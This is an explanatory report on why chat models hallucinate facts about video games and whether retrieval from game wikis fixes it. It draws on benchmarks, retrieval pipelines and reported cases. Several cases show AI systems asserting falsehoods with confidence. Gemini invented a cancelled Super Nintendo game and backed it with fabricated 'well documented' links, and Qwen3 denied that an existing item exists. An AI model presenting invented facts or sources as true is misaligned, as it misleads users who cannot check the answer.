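# Hallucinated domain knowledge in general-purpose language models, and whether retrieval from wikis fixes it

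## How a chat model answers a question about a game, with and without a wiki

General-purpose chat models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions on almost any subject, but in specialised domains they often make false statements, called hallucinations, as confidently as true ones. The usual remedy is to have the system look up reference pages before it answers. Video games are convenient for studying both the problem and the remedy because one game contains thousands of small facts, updates keep changing them, and anyone with a copy can check them. The reference pages usually come from a wiki, a website that its readers write and correct.

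*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests a range of models on questions of this kind, using a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) about the block-building game Minecraft. In one question, a player riding towards a fence gate asks how many armour points copper horse armour would provide. Armour points measure how much protection a piece of armour gives, and the answer is 4.

### What the weights hold

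Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in enormous amounts of text. The finished model keeps the weights but not the text. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model can state from its weights alone. A *closed-book test* measures this knowledge by making the model answer without search or documents. Each model also has a *knowledge cut-off*, the date after which its training data covers little or nothing.

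To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the reply so far is "Copper horse armor provides" and a number has to come next. If the training text stated the correct value, 4, often enough, 4 will be clearly more probable than the other candidates. If the training text never stated it, the model will still produce a number, and the sentence will be just as grammatical. The model learns to write such sentences from millions of similar ones, but it can learn the armor's value only from the few that state it.

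In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

Even so, larger models estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false items, according to the review of causes in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). But developers then train chat models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out. A chat model may therefore answer confidently even when it has internal signs that the answer could be wrong.

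### Why games are a niche domain

A domain is niche here if few documents state each of its facts, many things in it have similar names, it exists in several versions, and it changes often. Minecraft's copper equipment meets all four conditions, even though Minecraft is one of the best-known games in the world.

The game as a whole is famous, but the armour value of a single item appears on a wiki page, in a line of release notes and in a handful of guides. That makes it a *long-tail fact*, one that appears in so few documents that a model rarely saw it in training. The item names are also easy to confuse. Minecraft's notes for version 1.21.9 list a new copper chest, golem, golem statue, torch, bars, chain and lantern, along with copper tools and a copper helmet, chestplate, leggings and boots for the player. In that version, horse armour came in leather, copper, iron, gold and diamond, each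 with its own armour value.

The right answer can also depend on which version of the game a player has. Minecraft has a Java edition and a Bedrock edition, and Sportskeeda's *New copper horse armor will arrive soon in Minecraft copper update* reported that copper horse armour reached a test release of Java before it reached one of Bedrock. For a while, two players could have asked the same question and needed different answers. Updates also change the answers within an edition. Version 1.21.9 renamed the chain to "iron chain" and changed the recipe for copper trapdoors from six ingots for two trapdoors to four ingots for one, so every page with the old recipe became wrong for anyone who updated.

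People who build game assistants give a similar account. In *TCQA2*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe a system for the Chinese games company NetEase. They start from the observation that game terms are highly specialised and a game's rules differ from general knowledge, and they write that models trained on generic text often do poorly on game questions as a result.

### What a game wiki is

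A game wiki is meant to describe everything in a game. Items, creatures and rules get their own pages, and many wikis add walkthroughs and strategy. The wiki for Old School RuneScape, an online role-playing game, has about 40,000 articles, according to *We wrote a guide to help you get your wiki off Fandom* and a companion post (cook, 2026). The author, who writes under the pen name cook, runs Weird Gloop, a company that hosts the RuneScape, Minecraft and League of Legends wikis. Together its wikis receive tens of thousands of edits a day.

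Players make those edits. They settle disputes by discussion, appoint a few administrators, and on many wikis must cite a source for what they add. Developers sometimes help by sharing game data or answering questions. According to cook, game designers also often consult the wiki at work because it is better than their studio's internal documentation. As a wiki host, cook has an interest in praising wikis, but also deals with many studios.

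Wikipedia works in a similar way but covers far less of each game. Its editors discourage fine detail about fictional things, and some fan wikis broke away from it for this reason. In 2010, the main Star Wars wiki had an article of about 3,500 words on a minor character whose name on Wikipedia led only to a list. A model that can search only Wikipedia will seldom find the armour value of a particular item.

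Patch notes are the developer's own list of what changed in a release. They are authoritative, but a reader who wants to know the current state of the game has to combine years of them. They can also be loosely worded. Minecraft's notes for the test version that introduced copper horse armour list "Armor toughness: 4", and the notes for the finished version repeat the line. Toughness is a separate statistic from armour points in Minecraft, and the wiki lists the horse armour as having 4 armour points.

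Forums keep players' questions and answers in the order they were posted, and an old answer usually isn't updated when the game changes. Commercial guides are articles that websites publish to attract readers and advertising, and readers cannot correct them. Two of these guides disagree with the wiki and with each other about copper horse armour. GuruGamer's *How to get diamond horse armor in Minecraft* lists it at 5 points. Minecraft Search's *Copper Horse Armour* lists it at 2 and includes advice on repairing it by combining two damaged helmets, which suggests that the text was originally written about a helmet.

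Wikis have their own errors and outdated pages, and "the Minecraft wiki" can mean either of two sites. Fandom, a for-profit company, hosted the wiki until September 2023, when it moved to Weird Gloop, a host that its contributors chose after a discussion, as PC Gamer reported in *Minecraft wiki completes exit from Fandom*. People can still read and edit the old site, according to Fandom's own page on the wiki's history. *Why we're helping more wikis move away from Fandom* (Lee, 2024) describes keeping the old site open as Fandom's normal practice when a community leaves. Thakur and colleagues used the Weird Gloop site.

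### Retrieval, step by step

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means finding passages relevant to a question and giving them to the model before it answers. Thakur and colleagues describe their pipeline in enough detail to trace the copper question through it.

The researchers first copied 2,642 wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. They added nothing after that date, which is called the collection's *corpus cut-off*. The wiki's page on copper horse armour dates from 29 July 2025, the day of the test release, so no search of this collection can find it. The researchers created this gap on purpose, but it also occurs in ordinary products whenever the game updates before someone refreshes the copy.

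Next, a program cleaned the pages and cut them into 11,612 *chunks*, short pieces that the system stores and retrieves as single units. Each chunk had at most 1,500 characters, overlapped its neighbour by up to 250 and carried the title of its page. A cut in the wrong place can separate a row of numbers from its column headings. The cleaning also removed every section headed "History", which may have contained the evidence needed to answer questions about when an item changed.

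The system then searches the chunks, usually in two ways. One is keyword search, which compares words. The standard formula, BM25, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question. Rare words add more to the score, repeats of a word add less, and long chunks are marked down. Under the settings here, in a chunk of average length, a word that occurs twice counts 1.43 times as much as a word that occurs once, and further repeats can't raise that above 2.5 times. Keyword search is good at finding exact item names, but it fails when the player and the page use different words or even different spellings. Plain word matching doesn't match "armour" to "armor", for example.

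Embedding search compares texts by meaning, or something close to it. A second model turns the question and each chunk into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. The program treats each list as a direction in space and ranks chunks by the cosine of the angle between their direction and the question's. This lets a player describe a thing without naming it, but the search has trouble distinguishing things that are close in meaning. It can confuse golden horse armour with copper horse armour, and this player's question depends on the difference.

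The pipeline combines the top 20 chunks from each search by rank. A chunk in position *r* of a list scores 1/(60 + *r*), and its scores from the two lists are added together. This avoids comparing the searches' own scores, which are on different scales, and it favours chunks that both searches return. A chunk that comes first in one list but is missing from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016, while one that comes twentieth in both scores 2/80, or 0.025. As a result, if only the keyword search matched the exact item name, the right chunk can rank below chunks that appear in both lists.

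Many systems, including the NetEase assistant, add a reranker, a model that reads the question together with each candidate chunk and reorders the candidates. It is slower and more accurate than either search, but it can only reorder what they found. Because it judges relevance, it can also give a high rank to a passage on the armour points of iron horse armour when the question is about copper, even though the passage doesn't contain the answer.

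The program now places the highest-ranked chunks in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes. Thakur and colleagues used five chunks by default. For 91.0% of the 700 questions that their collection could answer, those five included the passage that the question was based on. For the other 63, the model didn't receive that passage, though another chunk may have stated the same fact. The instructions in the prompt also affect the answer. Some developers tell the model to use only the passages, but Thakur and colleagues also let it use parametric knowledge, so an error from that knowledge could appear alongside information from the wiki.

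Finally, the model writes the answer, which can be poor even when the search is perfect. One question was which mob, Minecraft's word for a creature, would make an attacking cave spider run away. According to the top passage, cave spiders "are scared of armadillos", but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that the context did not contain the answer.

### Three replies about copper horse armour

For the copper question, the search returned pages on horses and on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, replied that its passages did not contain the answer. It listed the four materials they covered and added that it would need information on whether a copper version exists. Saying that one lacks the information to answer is called *abstention*, and it was the right response here.

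Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, also had wiki passages and ran in a mode that works through a problem before answering. It answered that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points, then gave the value for golden horse armour instead. Thakur and colleagues use the term *premise denial* for asserting, without grounds, that the thing asked about does not exist.

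The passages did not justify the reply. They listed four materials and copper was not among them, but the list described the game in March 2025. A player can ask at any later date, so absence from an old copy of a wiki is no evidence about the game today. A model would have good grounds to deny that made-up items exist, such as "steel" tools, and the researchers removed questions about those. Their prompt did not warn the models that the game might contain newer things. Such a warning might reduce the denials, but they did not test it.

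Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta, answered that copper horse armour provides 8 points. This is *confabulation*, inventing an answer when neither the weights nor the documents contain one. Meta released the model in 2024, before the item existed, so it could not have memorised the number. The correct value is 4, but a guess of 4 would also have been confabulation. When Llama received the wiki passages, it abstained. The three replies therefore illustrate three kinds of behaviour and do not rank the models.

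Writers define *hallucination* differently. Kalai and colleagues apply it to plausible falsehoods, and mention a common alternative, output with no basis in the training data or the prompt. Mike Caulfield, who writes on checking claims online, argued that the term once meant things made up from nothing, and had become "nearly worthless" now that people used it for any error or imperfect summary. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, quoted the passage in September 2025.

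A hallucination here means any false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. This broad definition covers Llama's 8 and Qwen's denial, as well as errors that come from a source, which Caulfield would exclude. Willison addressed that objection in December 2024, after Google's search summary announced a sequel to the film *Encanto* based on a wiki for fans' imaginary films. Readers protested that the model had only summarised the search results. Willison agreed about the model but held that the system as a whole was still making untrue statements about the world. A *grounded answer* is one whose claims are fully supported by the passages or links given for it, so an answer grounded in a page like that one can still be false.

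## Reported cases of wrong answers about video games

Researchers wrote the copper horse armour question for a test. Players, journalists and developers have also reported wrong answers they came across while playing a game or looking something up. Some of those answers repeated a web page that was wrong. PC Gamer's *Google results insist a Bugsnax sequel is coming out next month* (2024) describes one such case, in which Google announced a sequel that the developers of *Bugsnax* were not making. In the other well-documented cases, nobody has traced the error to a page, and the model seems to have made up the answer.

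Most of these answers took a fact from another version of the game, described how games of that kind usually work, named something that doesn't exist, or left out part of the truth. These categories are based only on what the answers said. Nobody has shown how the models produced the answers, so any cause suggested for a particular one is partly a guess.

### Facts from another version of the game

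In the best-documented case, the player was a model. On 28 March 2025, Joel Zhang, an independent developer not affiliated with Google, began a live stream in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Pokémon Blue*, a Game Boy game about catching and training creatures. Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the experiment at length.

In *Pokémon Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys fresh water, soda pop or lemonade from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the remakes, *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, the guard instead wants TEA, an item that doesn't exist in the original. While playing the original, Gemini nevertheless concluded several times that it needed the TEA, and by Google's account it spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

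Gemini was working as an agent, acting, seeing the result and acting again thousands of times, whereas a chat model that made this mistake would have given one wrong answer. Zhang's program turned the game's memory into text, gave it to the model with a screenshot, and converted the model's decisions into button presses. Every 100 turns, the program replaced the record of recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. Gemini also kept a written list of goals, with primary, secondary and tertiary goals at the top.

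Gemini read these notes before each decision, so a false statement in them could remain after the reasoning that produced it was gone. Once the goals mentioned TEA, it appeared in the model's input on every turn as though it were an established fact about the game. Google calls this "context poisoning" and reports that it can take a very long time to undo. In another example, Gemini planned to enter and leave a house to try to make a guard move. Poisoned notes could also lead it to let all its Pokémon faint so that the game would move the player to the nearest Pokémon Center, which costs half the player's money.

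As a check, Zhang had another instance of Gemini read the same notes every 25 turns, criticise the play and try to point out hallucinations. Google lists this critic among the causes of the fixations, which is not very surprising, since it had the same training and notes as the player. Google's description of the program mentions no game guide beyond a few general tips on play and lists no web search tool, so neither instance could look up what the guard wanted.

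Gemini finished the game on 2 May, after 813 hours. A second run began on 22 May, with instructions for Gemini to act as a player completely new to the game and disregard what it already knew about events, item locations and where Pokémon appear. The instructions were meant to reduce hallucinations and to test more cleanly whether the model could reason its way through the game.

Google judged that the instruction had "at least partially worked", because Gemini avoided several hallucinations from other Pokémon games. But the instruction may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge, which Google thought could have hurt its play in a few critical places. The instruction applied to correct and incorrect knowledge alike, and the model had no reliable way to tell them apart. An agent can recover some of the missing information by exploring the game, but a chat model under the same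 instruction would need another source, such as a wiki page.

The second run took 406.5 hours, exactly half as long as the first. It would be easy to credit the new instruction, but several other things had changed:

- Zhang was still building the program during the first run and altered it whenever difficulties arose. A special tool for puzzles with boulders, for example, arrived only after Gemini had solved two of the four in a late dungeon without it. The second run had the finished program throughout.
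- The second run used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google found that changing the model had a strong effect on progress, although its example was a switch to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- Hours also depend on how quickly a model produces text. A faster version would finish sooner even if it played no better, and Google charts the number of actions for the whole game only for the second run.
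- The second run included the Seafoam Islands, an optional dungeon with five floors that Google considers probably the hardest in the game. This difference should have made the run slower.

Chance may also have contributed. One area that limits the player to 500 steps per visit took Gemini 17 attempts in the first run and 5 in the second. Because there was only one run under each set of conditions, Zhang would have needed several more with the same model and program, some with the instruction and some without, to measure how much of the saving came from the instruction. Google also doesn't report the total hours lost to the TEA, so the maximum the instruction could have saved is unknown.

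A similar mix-up seems to lie behind an answer from AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. When a player asked where to find the loaded dice in *Pokémon Sword and Shield*, the answer directed them to "the back entrance of the Celadon mansion" and then behind the Celadon Department Store. Creative Bloq's undated article *Google AI Overview gets Pokémon facts wrong, gamers are infuriated* reports that players on Reddit objected, saying nobody can get loaded dice in those games. The article relied on those players for the correction.

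Celadon City is in *Pokémon Blue*, and Gemini passed through it on both of its runs. The Overview therefore appears to have answered a question about one Pokémon game with the geography of another. The error may have come from the model's memory, or the search may have returned a passage about an older game. Creative Bloq did not identify the pages behind the answer, so this case is weaker evidence of an error in the model than the TEA case is.

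The player's question assumed that the item was in the game, and the correct reply was that it isn't. Qwen3 wrongly gave the same kind of reply about copper horse armour. Discouraging a model from denying that things exist would therefore prevent errors like Qwen3's but encourage the model to accept false assumptions like the player's.

### Guesses from what such games usually do

*Trash Goblin*, by the British studio Spilt Milk, is a game in which a goblin digs up trinkets, chisels the dirt off them and sells them in a shop. The player chisels by clicking the mouse, which can't damage the trinkets. Stephen Totilo, a journalist who writes the newsletter Game File, asked Google whether chiseling could damage them. The AI Overview contained the claim that trinkets "can be damaged while chipping away at the surrounding cruft", and a warning that hitting the parts directly attached to a trinket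 could break it.

Al-Sibai's *Google's AI Is Committing a Unique Evil*, in the online magazine Futurism, brought Totilo's report to a wider audience and added that Overviews had repeatedly given bad advice about the game. A blog reposted the article as *Gaming AI Giving Away False Tips* (2025) on 1 September 2025, so Overviews had given the answer by then. In the comments under a later issue of Game File, Totilo recalled that the studio had to deal with the false tips.

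The Overview's answer would be a reasonable guess from someone who had never played the game. Chiselling dirt off a delicate object can break it in real life, and the game's designer could easily have included the same rule. The advice about attached parts follows from the first claim, so it makes the answer more convincing without adding any evidence for it.

This kind of fact is also hard to look up, because guides and wikis mostly describe what can happen in a game and seldom list what can't. A search might well have found a good description of the chiselling with no mention of damage, because there was none. The model would then have had to decide what the omission meant. This is only a possible explanation here, but it suggests that a wiki could be accurate and up to date and still not answer the question.

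The wording of a search can also introduce an idea into the answer. The makers of *Slither.io*, an online snake game, posted a screenshot of the Overview for "Slither.io Netflix", which said the game was available on Netflix. They publicly objected that this was false, as reported in Clawsome Gamer's *Slither.io devs tell Google to fix dollar store off brand garbage*. An error on a web page could explain the answer equally well.

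Microsoft's Gaming Copilot appears to have made similar guesses about controls. Microsoft began offering a test version on Windows PCs on 18 September 2025, with a phone version to follow in October. According to Xbox's announcement, *Your Personal Gaming Sidekick Awaits* (2025), the assistant could recognise which game was running and respond to what was on the screen. Early testers had used it mainly to ask about quests, strategies and ways to build a character, which are the subjects that game wikis cover.

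A reviewer tried Copilot that autumn on the ROG Xbox Ally X, a handheld PC, for Gizmodo's *Microsoft Thinks Gamers Don’t Actually Want to Play Their Games*. The reviewer asked how to swap or put away weapons in *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle*. Copilot said to press the bumper, a button on the top edge of the controller, and use an "item wheel", but players swap weapons with the d-pad, the cross-shaped control on the front. Copilot also said to "nudge the thumbstick" to lean around corners, which the reviewer found was wrong too. The reviewer could check both answers in the game.

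Many console action games open an item wheel with a bumper, so Copilot may have described the genre's usual controls. It may instead have taken the controls from a different Indiana Jones game or from a bad guide. Gizmodo published the answers without any sources for them, so "typical of the genre" is only a plausible label.

On 5 May 2026 Asha Sharma, the head of Xbox, announced that Microsoft would wind down Copilot on mobile and stop developing it for consoles, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Xbox is ditching Microsoft's Copilot AI* (2026). Neowin's *Microsoft's Gaming Copilot AI is being retired on Xbox* named the same two versions. Sharma's statement did not mention the Windows version, which Gizmodo had tested.

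Sharma later told Bloomberg that console players "aren't excited about that experience" (Parreno, 2026, *It Was An Xbox Decision*). Players might lose interest in an assistant because its answers are wrong, but Sharma did not give that as the reason, so the withdrawal is not evidence about accuracy.

### An invented game

For a joke, a Game File reader asked Gemini for a game whose title had four words, each beginning with K. Gemini could not name a released game that fitted, but it suggested *King K. Rool's Krazy Kartoon Kapers*, which it called a "well-known" cancelled game for the Super Nintendo. When the reader asked for sources, Gemini replied that the game was "well documented" and gave three links, none of which worked. It apologised after the reader objected.

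The title doesn't meet the request, since it has six words and one of them begins with R. King K. Rool is a real character, a villain from Nintendo's *Donkey Kong Country*. The invented game combined his name with a plausible format, and a cancelled game is convenient to invent because nobody expects to find a copy.

The only evidence is one reader's comment, without a transcript, and dead links don't prove that a game never existed. But a search tool normally returns the addresses of pages it has found, so three dead links out of three suggest that Gemini composed the addresses in the same way as the title. Links in an answer therefore don't prove that the system looked anything up, and someone has to open them to check.

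### Answers that leave something out

Gizmodo's reviewer asked Gaming Copilot how to get more Kudos, a resource that players of *Hades II* spend on decorating their camp. Copilot replied that the player needed to complete more runs (attempts to fight through the game). Completing runs does earn Kudos, but Copilot left out that players can also earn it by selling spare items to a character called the Wretched Broker.

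Whether this counts as a hallucination depends on how one reads the reply. Completing runs does earn Kudos, but "You need to complete more runs" falsely implies that there is no other way. A test that accepted any correct method would mark the answer right, even though the other method would have been more useful to a player with a bag full of unwanted items.

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because everything in the answer works when the player tries it. They may also be the easiest errors for a wiki to fix, since a page about a resource will often list every way to get it. But if the two methods ended up in different chunks and the search returned only one, the model could give the same incomplete answer and cite a source for it.

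The same reviewer asked how to balance picture quality and speed in *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle*. Copilot suggested, among other things, lowering the resolution to 720p, although the handheld could already run the game at around 40 frames per second at 1080p. The reviewer called this bad advice. Another player might prefer the smoother picture, so this complaint is about judgement, unlike the one about the wrong buttons.

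### A list that ChatGPT could not put in order

Totilo also tried the free version of ChatGPT when he wondered whether a new edition of *Super Mario Bros. Wonder* had the longest title of any Nintendo game. He asked it to take the information from a web page of titles and put it in a useful order. The reply included the claim that the new title "would likely land near the very top (possibly top 3)". In the comments on his Game File article, Totilo wrote that ChatGPT had immediately failed to do the job well. A reader's reference to Claude Opus 4.6 places the exchange in 2026.

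This failure differs from the others because the user had supplied a source. The question also had an exact answer that anyone could get by counting, so the hedge "possibly top 3" was strange. One reader of Game File wrote that chat models often cannot open a page and may infer its contents from old knowledge. Others pointed out that a model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, so it has no direct access to the letters it is supposed to count. They recommended making the model write a short program to sort the titles by length.

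Nobody tested these explanations on Totilo's question. If the second explanation is correct, better retrieval would not have helped, because the page contained the titles and the missing step was arithmetic. Wikis have many tables that could prompt similar questions, such as which weapon does the most damage for its price.

### Which products could already search

| Case | Date | Product | Type of error | Access to search or a source | Who checked |
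|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA in *Pokémon Blue* | March to May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro as an agent | Another version | No search listed | Google |
| Loaded dice | Undated | AI Overviews | Probably another version | Search | Players on Reddit |
| *Trash Goblin* | By 1 September 2025 | AI Overviews | Probably typical of such games | Search | Totilo |
| *Indiana Jones* controls | Autumn 2025 | Gaming Copilot | Possibly typical of such games | Not stated | Gizmodo's reviewer |
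| Kudos in *Hades II* | Autumn 2025 | Gaming Copilot | Partial answer | Not stated | Gizmodo's reviewer |
| *Krazy Kartoon Kapers* | 2026 | Gemini | Invented game | Not stated | A reader |
| Longest Nintendo title | 2026 | ChatGPT, free version | Failure to rank a list | User pointed to a page | Totilo |

The AI Overviews cases are the most relevant to whether retrieval fixes wrong answers, because AI Overviews already used retrieval. An Overview appears on a page of search results and lists its sources. Google also reports that it trained its models from Gemini 2.0 onwards to use Google Search, and that Gemini 2.5 can check an answer by searching again after reading the first results. Google was using its latest models for AI Overviews by June 2025, before the *Trash Goblin* story appeared.

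Access to the web did not prevent these errors, but the reports don't show where the process failed. The search may have missed a page with the answer. There may have been no such page, which is quite possible for a small game like *Trash Goblin*. Or the model may have misread the right passage, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with the cave spider. Better search would address the first problem, a fuller wiki the second, and a better model the third. Someone would have had to save the linked pages with the answer to tell which problem occurred.

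### Why the cases cannot give an error rate

None of these reports includes the total number of questions the product answered. Google said in 2025 that AI Overviews had more than 1.5 billion users a month. If one in a thousand of them saw one wrong answer in a month, that would be 1.5 million wrong answers, more than enough to account for these reports. The reports could therefore have come from a product that is nearly always right or from one that is often wrong.

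People also choose what to publish. A breakable trinket or an imaginary Super Nintendo game makes a better story than an armour value that is off by one, and correct answers are rarely reported. Some writers also have a stake in the subject. The editor who wrote about the loaded dice for Creative Bloq acknowledged that AI Overviews were hurting publishers like her own. The directions to Celadon were still wrong, but such interests may affect which stories get written.

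Other errors that an expert would catch go unnoticed because the people most likely to need an answer are beginners, who don't know enough to doubt it. One player in the Reddit thread had thought Google's AI was decent on unfamiliar topics, but lost faith in all its earlier answers after asking it about Pokémon.

Users who correct a model can also be mistaken, so a defensible answer may be reported as a hallucination unless someone checks it against the game. A reader of Game File asked an AI how many Metroids the player has to defeat in *Metroid II* and was told 47. After watching a video of the game, the reader decided the true number was 39. The game's counter does start at 39, but more Metroids hatch near the end, so 47 is defensible and may be the better answer.

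A screenshot shows only one reply, and the next might be different. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different answers about Kalai's birthday. Nobody who reported these game answers published a count of how often the same question produced the same mistake. Totilo also used ChatGPT's default, and several readers told him that a paid version, given more time to reason, would have done better than the free one.

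## Tests without retrieval: how often models are wrong about rare facts, and why they guess

Closed-book tests can measure error rates, which players' reports cannot, because researchers record every answer, right or wrong. The largest tests cover general knowledge and professional subjects, so they are weak evidence about any particular game, but they show how accuracy changes as facts get rarer.

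### Counting the documents behind a fact

Most companies keep their training text secret, so it is hard to find out how often a given fact appears in it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies models whose training text is public. The largest of these is BLOOM, with 176 billion weights.

"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mentioned both the main person or thing in the question and the one in the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counted if it mentioned Dante and Florence. BLOOM got 25% of the questions right when about 10 documents mentioned both names, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

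A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Ten counted documents may therefore include only three or four that state the fact.

The number of documents that mentioned just one of the two names was a weaker predictor of whether the model would be right. When the two names appeared together fewer than five times, the fame of either one no longer predicted accuracy. Minecraft's fame therefore does little to help a model recall the armour value of one item.

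Kandpal and colleagues used human annotators to test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, and the annotators did best on the questions with the fewest documents. They had the relevant text in front of them, though, so their results reflect reading more than memory.

A retraining experiment gave better evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, then chose 100 questions from each band of document counts and deleted every document that mentioned both names, about 30% of the training text. A second model trained on the remainder did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents. The first model had already done badly on questions with few documents, so accuracy on those had little room to fall. The experiment is good evidence that plentiful documents cause correct answers, but it provides little evidence about the difference between two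 documents and ten.

More training text of the same sort would probably not help much. Across five large text collections, the researchers found that subjects rare in one were usually rare in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Bigger models did help, but the researchers estimated from BLOOM's trend on questions about rare subjects that competitive accuracy would take around a quadrillion weights, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM had. That estimate assumes that only size changes, so it is a poor guide to models trained by newer methods.

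### Common and rare subjects

Sun, Xu and colleagues (*Head-to-Tail*, 2023) measured popularity instead of counting documents, so they could test models whose training data is secret. For example, they ranked films by votes and divided the ranking into three groups that each received a third of all the votes. The most popular group, the "head", contained 767 titles. The least popular, the "tail", contained about 7.5 million, or more than 99.9% of the titles. They did the same for people, books, academic work and a general collection of Wikipedia subjects, and wrote about 18,000 questions, with equal numbers from each group.

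The prompt asked for a short answer and told the model to reply "unsure" if it was not confident. The results for two of the models, as percentages of all questions, were:

| Group | GPT-4: right | GPT-4: wrong | GPT-4: unsure | Llama 2 70B: right | Llama 2 70B: wrong | Llama 2 70B: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 40.3 | 23.3 | 36.4 | 16.2 | 30.3 | 53.5 |
| Torso (middle) | 33.4 | 19.7 | 46.9 | 13.2 | 33.0 | 53.8 |
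| Tail | 19.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

Llama 2 and GPT-4 both answered fewer questions correctly when the subjects were rarer, but only Llama 2 gave more wrong answers. GPT-4 gave fewer because it answered "unsure" much more often. Its other answers were still less reliable for rare subjects, with 37% wrong for the most popular subjects (the head) and 46% wrong for the least popular (the tail).

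GPT-4 answered fewer than half of the head questions correctly. These questions covered the most popular subjects in each collection, though even popular subjects have some obscure facts.

### What newer models leave out

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models for everything they knew about a subject rather than a single fact. Each model had to return a list of short statements, or an empty list if it didn't know the subject. A second model then compared the list with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents.

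The comparison gives *precision*, the share of the model's statements that the documents support, and *recall*, the share of the facts in the documents that the model's list covers. If a page contains 20 facts about a creature and a model makes four statements, three of which match facts on the page, its precision is 3/4, or 0.75, and its recall is 3/20, or 0.15.

To see how popularity affects these numbers, Giordano and Razniewski sorted subjects by how many statements each one has on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They tested three models on 200 subjects from each group:

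| Statements on Wikidata | GPT-5.4: precision | GPT-5.4: recall | DeepSeek V3.2: precision | DeepSeek V3.2: recall | Llama 4 Scout: precision | Llama 4 Scout: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 0.757 | 0.242 | 0.512 | 0.264 | 0.511 | 0.075 |
| 20 to 49 | 0.745 | 0.285 | 0.510 | 0.277 | 0.533 | 0.059 |
| 50 or more | 0.792 | 0.387 | 0.630 | 0.362 | 0.542 | 0.081 |

GPT-5.4 covered far more of the facts about popular subjects than about obscure ones, but its claims about obscure subjects were almost as well supported. This complicates the older finding that rarity makes models wrong, because rarity mostly made GPT-5.4's lists less complete. DeepSeek V3.2 fits that finding better, since its precision was clearly higher for the most popular subjects.

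Part of the difference comes from who chooses the fact. *Head-to-Tail* tested models on facts the researchers chose, while *Beyond Questions* let the model list what it knew and leave out the rest. A player who asks for an item's armour value has already chosen the fact, so steady precision on open-ended lists is little help to them. If the model doesn't know the value, it can avoid misleading the player only by abstaining.

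The least popular subjects in this test were not very obscure either. Each had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten statements on Wikidata, a standard that few individual game items would meet.

A precision of 0.75 may also understate how many statements were true, because the documents might not mention a true statement or the search might miss the passage that supports it. When Giordano and Razniewski tested their judge on facts taken from the Wikipedia articles themselves, it accepted only 91.5%. In the main experiment, which used a different sample, the documents contradicted just 6.7% of GPT-5.4's statements and left another 8.9% undecided.

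Low recall doesn't always mean that a model lacks the knowledge. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, twice as many as in any other category, and the researchers suspect that its safety training discourages it from talking about individuals. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects with brief reasoning, but for only 15 with long reasoning. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. The gain in recall seems to come mainly from answering more often. Longer reasoning didn't change the results much for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a player can't count on a longer "thinking" mode to recover a rare fact.

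The researchers also tested the models on 100 things that do not exist, including a "Valdora Strait" and an international airport in Andorra. The right response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 gave answers for 22 of them, with 213 statements in total; DeepSeek V3.2 for 43, with 1,944 statements; and Llama 4 Scout for 91, with 617. One of the 100 was the iPhone 19 Pro, which could easily become a real product. If it does, a model that learned to deny its existence will be wrong in the same way Qwen3 was about copper horse armour.

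### How often the leading models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who work for the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test in *AA-Omniscience* designed to separate what a model knows from how often it guesses. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), meaning they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones.

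Scores have since risen a great deal. In October 2026 the company released a harder edition without the questions that most models could already answer. The results page for the new edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives three measures:

- Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the percentage of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly. The others are partial answers and abstentions.
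- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining costs nothing.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between the two implies that it answered about 12% of questions wrong and the other 9% partially or not at all. Even the best model on this test therefore guessed wrong on about 12 of every 21 questions it did not get right, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

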